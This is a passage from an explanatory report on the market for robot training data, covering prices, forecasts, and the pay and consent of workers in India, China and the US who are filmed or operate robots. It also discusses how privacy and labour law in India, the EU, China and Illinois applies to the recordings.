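Investment can also come with an obligation to buy. According to Lao Tai, some investors require a company to spend 0.5 or 0.7 yuan on purchases for each yuan it receives, which he considers fairly decent. Others demand two or three yuan. These purchases may be real, but the company might not have made them otherwise.

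LatePost's reporting supports part of this. Ding writes that when a leading robotics company applied to list in late 2025, its auditors made it exclude some revenue from related parties. He also writes that four of the five largest customers in another company's prospectus were local governments or had links to the state. This is evidence that some reported demand isn't independent, but it doesn't confirm the sham delivery or the cash, for which Lao Tai is still the only source. A joint venture that actually records data also differs from an exchange of invoices, even if both make a prospectus look better.

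### The price of 876 million hours

Goldberg's estimate of the shortage, which converts a language model's training text into reading time, comes to 876 million hours. At the Chinese prices of October and November 2026, that many hours would cost:

| Kind of data | Yuan per hour | Total in yuan | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw single-camera video | 15–20 | 13–18 billion | 1.9–2.5 billion |
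| Robot-free data in general | 100–300 | 88–263 billion | 13–38 billion |
| Teleoperated data | 500–1,000 | 440–880 billion | 63–125 billion |

The first total is surprisingly low, about what the same language model's text would cost as $20 books. But it covers only video without action labels. Processing the video at 500 to 700 yuan an hour would add 440 to 610 billion yuan, making it about as expensive as teleoperation. Automatic labelling would cost far less, and the size of that saving affects the total more than the price of the video does.

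A buyer also can't get 876 million different hours at a price that depends partly on selling the same hours repeatedly. If the buyer insisted on new footage, paying people to record it would alone cost about 44 billion yuan, at 50 yuan per accepted hour.

There are too few robots to collect 876 million hours by teleoperation quickly. A robot used four hours a day, 250 days a year, records 1,000 hours a year. Collecting the total in three years would therefore take 292,000 robots, about 500 times as many Kuavos as Leju sold in 2025. They would cost 90 billion yuan at Leju's average price and need nearly 600,000 operators. An order that large would change the prices of robots and labour, perhaps raising them at first and then lowering them as factories expanded.

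No developer has shown that robots need this much data, and each further hour is worth less than the one before, so neither total is a forecast. A more realistic purchase would be a collection like the one used for GR00T 2, which has 413,000 robot-free hours and 23,500 teleoperated hours. At 100 to 300 yuan per robot-free hour and 500 to 1,000 yuan per teleoperated hour, it would cost 53 to 147 million yuan, or about $8 million to $21 million. NVIDIA may have paid quite different prices, but a large robotics company could afford any figure in that range.

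### A forecast of 174 billion yuan

The Chinese brokerage Zheshang Securities expects the market to grow very fast. Its report of 28 October 2026, which 易 describes, gives these figures for its middle scenario:

| Year | Market for robot training data |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.1 billion yuan |
| 2027 | 19.3 billion yuan |
| 2030 | 174.1 billion yuan |

That is ninefold growth in one year, then roughly a doubling every year until 2030. Egocentric video makes up 102.8 billion yuan of the 2030 figure. At 100 to 300 yuan an hour, buyers would have to buy between 340 million and a billion hours that year. Zheshang assumes prices will fall, which would mean even more hours. At 20 yuan an hour, the total for that one year would be over 5 billion hours, nearly six times Goldberg's total. About 2.6 million people could record that much by working 2,000 hours each, so it is physically possible. But developers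 would probably have little reason to want it unless new hours keep improving their robots much more than the experiments so far suggest.

Strong recent demand makes the forecast for 2027 look less extreme. The motion-capture company Noitom says single orders are growing from tens of thousands of hours towards a million. According to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model*, a Shenzhen company that puts recording devices on factory workers was struggling to keep up with orders in July, after seeing little interest the year before. One customer asked Lao Tai for several hundred thousand hours within the month. For now, Chinese robotics companies have the money to buy data, having raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, about 45 times what Zheshang expects the whole data market to be worth this year.

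Lao Tai worries that robot makers will stop spending it. He expects each of them to hold hundreds of thousands of hours of data by the end of 2026, perhaps over a million, and then to spend three to six months cleaning it and training on it. They may buy little in the meantime. If their models don't improve, they will have no reason to start buying again, and if their share listings fail, they may not have the money. Data companies would be left with unsold recordings, and he thinks once one starts selling cheaply, the others will follow.

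A pause would hurt training centres most. A centre with 100 robots at Leju's price loses about 28,000 yuan a day in depreciation, or 5 million yuan in six months, even if it sends every operator home. A company that pays shopkeepers by the hour can stop recruiting. Yuan said in July that at most five Chinese companies, including his own, were making money from egocentric video. Many of the others would therefore enter a pause without savings.

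Better models might not help every vendor either. GR00T 2 learned new tasks from five robot demonstrations or fewer. If that becomes normal, developers will have much less reason to pay a centre to record the same task thousands of times, though they may still want human video of unfamiliar places. Robots good enough to work for customers will also record their own data. Xi Yue, co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, told Yicai Global that the company's first logistics robots took several months on the job to improve, and that later ones might need only a few weeks if they had better data.

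## The people who are recorded

People who film their chores at home or operate robots full-time usually know that the recordings will be used to train robots. Employees who wear a camera during their normal work often don't know this, and some get no extra pay for being recorded.

### Three ways of working

Home filming is gig work. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old in Chennai who straps a phone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes. Objectways pays her 250 rupees (about $2.60) per hour of video. The company's app announces "hands not detected" when she records badly. DoorDash, the US delivery company, launched an app in March that pays couriers to film chores, according to PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*. Home filmers can mostly choose when they work,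 but they supply the home and often the phone, and may earn nothing for rejected video.

Employees have less choice. Their employer makes a deal with a data company, whose staff hand out cameras at the start of a shift. The employees then do their usual job for their usual wage, sometimes with extra pay.

Shopkeepers are in between, since they can refuse but are also recorded at their usual work. Kava and Sigamany describe in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* how the staffing company Instawork recruited stallholders in a Bengaluru market. Its representatives told them the footage would train robots, and told several that such robots might eventually do their kind of work. But nobody signed a contract, and a grocer who had worn a camera for five days had been paid for only two.

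Robot operators have the most conventional employment terms. They earn a wage for each shift, their employer supplies the equipment, and the employer normally bears the loss from a bad recording. The work can be very repetitive. At Objectways, staff who do similar work with handheld grippers in mock rooms repeat a task, such as screwing on bottle tops, about 100 times.

### From the advertised rate to take-home pay

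Maniformer, the Chinese data company, advertised pay of 45 yuan an hour on its crowdsourcing platform. When 易 tried it in October, the base rate was 20 yuan per accepted hour, plus a bonus of 0, 20, 23 or 25 yuan an hour depending on how much accepted video a person produced that day. The reporter recorded about 30 minutes of tasks such as wiping a table. The platform accepted just over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan.

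The recorder's rental has a one-week minimum, so even at the cheapest rate, 19 yuan a day, a newcomer without a bonus needs almost seven accepted hours just to cover it. Suppose someone records six hours a day and the platform accepts three quarters of it:

| Pay per accepted hour | Left per recorded hour, rental at 19 yuan a day | Left per recorded hour, rental at 39 yuan a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 yuan, no bonus | 12 yuan | 8.5 yuan |
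| 45 yuan, top bonus | 31 yuan | 27 yuan |

The next table compares pay in three countries, converted at 95 rupees or 7 yuan to the dollar. The earlier estimate of teleoperation costs used the same operator wages.

| Country | Work | Quoted pay per hour | After rejected video and rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Filming at home for Objectways | $2.60 | $1.30, if half the video earns nothing |
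| India | Wearing a camera in a Karur textile factory | Normal wage of about $0.40 | Unchanged |
| China | Filming for Maniformer's platform | $2.90–6.40 | $1.20–4.40 |
| China | Wearing a camera in a clothing factory | $1.40 on top of the normal wage | Unchanged |
| China | Operating a robot | $3.00–3.70 | Unchanged |
| US | Filming at home, one Los Angeles case | $40 | Unknown |
| US | Operating a robot | $25–35 | Unchanged |

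The estimate for home filming in India assumes that Objectways doesn't pay for the half of its contractors' footage that it can't use. That assumption may be wrong. The Los Angeles figure comes from a man who earned $80 for two hours of washing dishes and wiping a stove, which is 15 times Sriramyachandra's rate. His pay was probably unusual, because Yang reports that the hourly wage for US filmers can reach three times the wage in India or Vietnam. Rates also differ between companies. PYMNTS describes a medical student in Nigeria who earns $15 an hour from micro1 for tasks such as making his bed.

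### A textile worker in Karur

Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons at Texworth, a textile factory in Karur, southern India. She has worked there for ten years, six days a week from about 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., and earns $90 a month. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes three men handing out GoPros and smart glasses on the factory floor in October. Kirubakaran said it was the third time someone had told her to wear a camera. She learned from NPR's reporter that the footage was for training robots, and said nobody had told her anything about it.

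At Sriramyachandra's rate, Kirubakaran could earn her monthly wage with about 34 hours of video. The comparison is a little unfair, because home filming offers no steady job and may not pay for every hour. But it shows that even a small extra payment from her employer for the recording would have made a real difference to her income.

Objectways collects data in Karur. Its chief executive, Ravi Shankar (Yang calls him Ravi Rajalingam), told NPR that his Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't find people to do, such as tapping rubber trees, dusting solar panels in remote areas and destemming chillies. This partly answers fears about jobs, but it doesn't explain why Kirubakaran didn't know what the camera was for. Other workers in Karur seem to have known more. In a video report from a textile factory there, one woman said her recordings were for robotics, and a man involved in the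 project said all the employees had consented.

### The cameras near Delhi

The best-documented dispute took place in March and April at two garment factories near Delhi. One belongs to Pearl Apparel and the other to Pearl Global, an unrelated company that supplies brands such as Zara and Gap. The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back*, first published by openDemocracy, is based on interviews with 20 workers at the factories. The cameras came from Egolab.AI, a startup that two Indian teenagers founded in January.

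Human resources staff at Pearl Apparel told tailors that clients would see the quality of their work and place more orders. A manager there later said that senior management hadn't explained the cameras, so staff had told people the video was for training other workers. Some of the tailors suspected that AI was involved. They opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and voices.

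Other workers were told that the cameras would measure how they spent their time, but not that Egolab planned to sell the video to robot developers. Egolab did offer factories free productivity reports in return for the footage. Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* describes a sample report, which estimated that workers were idle for 2.2 hours a day, costing the factory 33,000 rupees, and noted that people had gathered near the wearer of camera 02.

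The workers got a carton of mango drink for wearing the cameras. Several complained that the headsets became hot and gave them headaches. They began taking the headsets off, or putting them on and off to spoil the footage, and a manager said that nobody wore one for a full eight-hour shift. The trial ended after about two weeks. There were also strikes over wages and working conditions in the area at the time, so it is hard to tell whether the resistance to the cameras ended the trial.

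Egolab's documents describe the workers as volunteers who could withdraw at any time. Its head of business operations, Arnav Kabra, told Scroll that the company had obtained consent "in our own way" and didn't elaborate. Neither Build AI, the US company that bought Egolab in March, nor the two factory owners responded to openDemocracy.

Two factories can't represent all of India, but a Guardian investigation in June found much the same elsewhere. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* reports that factories were paid, while workers said they got nothing extra.

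### Public and official reaction

A video of Pearl Global's tailors wearing the cameras went viral in April, and Indian news channels warned that workers were training their replacements. India's oldest trade union said that using workers to build automation tools adds to existing exploitation, according to Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026).

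The government's reported response concerns homes rather than factories. Pronto, an app for booking household help, had been recording its workers in customers' homes to train AI. It said this was a pilot covering 0.1% of customers and that the customers' consent was mandatory. Business Standard (2026) cites a report that the IT ministry is looking into the recordings. OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, names a different startup, Human Archive, as the one under investigation. The evidence about Pronto is stronger, since several reports link the ministry's inquiry to it.

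### Who can agree to a recording

Pronto asked its customers for permission, which is necessary but doesn't cover everyone in the recording. Pasi (2026) points out in *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap* that these protections largely leave out the domestic worker wearing the camera. At the factories near Delhi, the owners let Egolab in, but the people on camera say they never agreed. An owner's permission doesn't mean that a tailor has agreed to be recorded, and even a tailor who says yes may be afraid of what would happen if he refused.

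The cameras also record people who just happen to be there. The Bengaluru grocer's camera recorded his customers handing over money. A home recording can include a child, who can't give meaningful consent. Companies often promise to blur faces and mute voices, but they do this after recording. Egolab made both promises, yet the tailors could hear their own conversations on the memory cards.

Bystanders have started to object to wearable cameras. In a dispute unrelated to robot data, Meta and an Instagram creator received a legal notice for 20.5 million rupees, or about $216,000, after an encounter in a Delhi café, according to Hindustan Times' *Can you be filmed without knowing it?* (2026). A developer collecting a million hours of robot training video in shops and homes will record many people who never agreed to it.

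### Taking a recording back

PYMNTS, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that people who film at home often sign contracts with irrevocable licences, which let companies reuse their data indefinitely. None of the workers interviewed knew how companies would store or share their data. Some asked whether they could have it deleted, and micro1 declined to say whether it honours such requests.

Deleting a video before training is easy if the company has kept track of the copies. After training, that video and everyone else's have all changed the policy's parameters, and no single part of the policy contains one person's contribution. The surest remedy is to retrain the policy without the video. Someone who recorded 40 hours of a million-hour collection contributed 0.004% of it, so a developer is unlikely to retrain voluntarily for one person. Other methods make a model "unlearn" examples with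 less computation, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed all of an example's influence.

### The law in India

India's main privacy law is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. Egolab's documents claimed that its recordings complied with the Act, but most of the Act's consent rules don't take effect until mid-2027. Law.asia's *Gig workers' personal data protection* explains that rules from 2011 make consent the only basis for handling sensitive data, including biometrics. But those rules define biometrics by their use in authentication, so ordinary video of someone sewing probably doesn't count as biometric data.

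When the new rules take effect, companies will generally need consent or a listed "legitimate use" to process personal data. Section 7(i) allows processing without consent for employment purposes or to protect the employer from loss. Pasi argues that this could cover productivity reports, but not selling the footage to AI companies. That seems right, because otherwise an employer could treat almost any sale of its employees' data as an employment purpose.

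It is less clear whether footage of hands is personal data at all. Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a research organization in Bengaluru, told Scroll that such footage falls outside the law because nobody can easily trace whose hand trained a model. Pasi thinks the law probably covers at least the raw recordings. His argument is stronger for Egolab's footage because the company's staff wrote each camera's serial number next to the wearer's ID, and the cameras recorded voices. After a company removes these links, the footage may no longer count as personal data, but the Act has no explicit test for when that happens.

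The Act has other gaps. A data company might try to use its exemption for research that meets certain standards (EY, 2025). The Act covers processing abroad only when it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. It may not apply to a US developer that trains on exported video but sells no robots in India, although it would still apply to the Indian company that collected the video. The Act does require verifiable consent from a parent for anyone under 18.

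Labour law gives recorded workers little extra protection. India's Industrial Relations Code requires employers to give notice of new techniques that are likely to cost jobs. That rule could apply when a factory installs robots, but it probably doesn't cover filming workers years earlier for another company's robot.

### The law in the EU, China and Illinois

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation would make Kirubakaran's situation hard to defend. Under it, anyone who collects personal data must tell people what the data is for and who will receive it. Consent must be freely given, and regulators say employees can rarely give it freely because they depend on their employer. An employer could instead claim a legitimate interest, but would have to weigh it against the workers' rights. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, but this doesn't cover filming for pay,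 so bystanders at home have rights too.

These rules also apply based on where a company is established, so a robot maker established in Germany has to comply even when the people in its videos are in India. People can withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing illegal. If a developer trained a model on data unlawfully, EU data-protection authorities say they can order it to delete the data and, in some cases, the model.

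Workers in some EU countries can also act together. German works councils, which employees elect, have a say over any technical system that can monitor performance or behaviour. A head camera qualifies, so Egolab's trial could not have gone ahead in a German factory with a works council unless the council had agreed or lost in arbitration.

China's Personal Information Protection Law lets an employer process data without consent when this is necessary for managing staff under properly adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. Selling recordings to a robot company hardly meets that test. A company that relies on consent to pass personal information to another company must get separate consent for the transfer, after telling the person who will receive the information and why. That would be difficult in the Chinese subcontracting chains described earlier, where the person with the camera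 may never know the final buyer. People can withdraw consent, and collecting data about children under 14 requires a guardian's agreement. China's Labour Contract Law also requires employers to discuss rules on matters such as pay and working hours with staff or their representatives.

Illinois's strict Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's hand geometry. An employer may make signing the release a condition of the job. But the Act forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from biometric identifiers, even with the person's permission. If the software that reconstructs a person's finger joints produces a "scan of hand geometry", selling the result in Illinois could be illegal.

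A data company would have a reasonable defence, though. The Act excludes photographs, and a federal appeals court held in 2024, in a case about Meta's face recognition, that the Act doesn't cover data that can't identify anyone. Joint positions may not be enough to identify a person, although finger lengths can be calculated from them. The potential damages are $1,000 per person for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one, so a company that recorded 10,000 people in Illinois could owe $10 million to $50 million.

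### Owning a skill

The authors in *Bartz* could claim about $3,000 per book because they owned copyrights. A tailor has no similar right to the way she turns a hem. Copyright can protect a video of her doing it, but not the method, and the company that recorded the video will usually own it. If a robot learns her method from the video, she has no claim to a share of the revenue from the robot unless a contract gives her one.

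Privacy law doesn't fill this gap, because it gives people control over information that identifies them, not over know-how. Pasi describes a recorded shift as producing two things of value, a garment for the factory and a dataset for a separate market, but the worker's wage was set with only the garment in mind.

Kapoor argues for collective data rights, since the recordings affect workers as a group. A union could demand a fee for every recorded hour or a veto over sales. This approach is more realistic than paying each person for their influence on a robot, which would be very difficult to track and might earn them tiny sums. Collective bargaining would still be weak where workers are easy to replace or, like home filmers, never meet. If one factory's workers demanded a high fee, a buyer could look elsewhere for similar sewing footage.

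### Extra income or training a replacement

"Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" Sriramyachandra asked AFP. The pay is a good reason to take the work for someone who already does housework unpaid and can't easily take a job outside the home. Sriramyachandra may buy a robot herself one day. Objectways' chief executive told AFP that "some jobs are supposed to be taken over" so that people can do better things. Manish Agarwal, whose company Humyn Labs also collects recordings in India, denies that robots will steal jobs and expects people and robots to work together, according to Dawn.

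Kapoor told NPR that the factory recordings are "exploitation of labor". Her objection doesn't conflict with Sriramyachandra's enthusiasm, because they are talking about different arrangements. A person can reasonably sell video of her own kitchen for a price she likes, but a factory worker who doesn't know what the camera is for can't judge whether the deal is fair.

So far, the job losses are only expected. OECD's *Viral Videos of Indian Factory Workers Wearing Cameras Spark AI Automation Fears* (2026), another AI-generated summary, recorded fears in April but no actual harm. Scroll and openDemocracy also describe workers who worry that robots will replace them, but none who have been replaced. Most of the Pearl Global tailors Scroll met doubted that it would happen. One said that a shirt might be easy but a coat takes real skill.

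For now, robots are too expensive to replace Indian workers. NPR mentions a household robot that sells for $20,000, which is more than 18 years of Kirubakaran's wages. If it lasted five years, it would cost $4,000 a year before electricity and repairs, nearly four times what she earns. Kapoor and Objectways' chief executive agree that people will remain cheaper in India, at least in the near future.

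But Kirubakaran packs goods for a foreign brand, so her job could disappear without a robot entering her factory. At $20 an hour, a full-time worker in a rich country costs about $40,000 a year, so a capable $20,000 robot would pay for itself there in months. The brand could then move sewing and packing closer to its customers. This would require robots that handle cloth much better than today's, and nobody knows when they will exist. Amit Basole, an economist at Azim Premji University, doubts that India could retrain workers and move them into new occupations quickly enough if jobs started to disappear.

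The recording work may not last either. Puneet Jindal of Labellerr AI told Yang that human recordings are a "no-brainer" for the next three years, but that better simulation, or AI that converts YouTube videos to a first-person view, could later replace them. Home filmers would then lose this income, even if robots still could not do housework.
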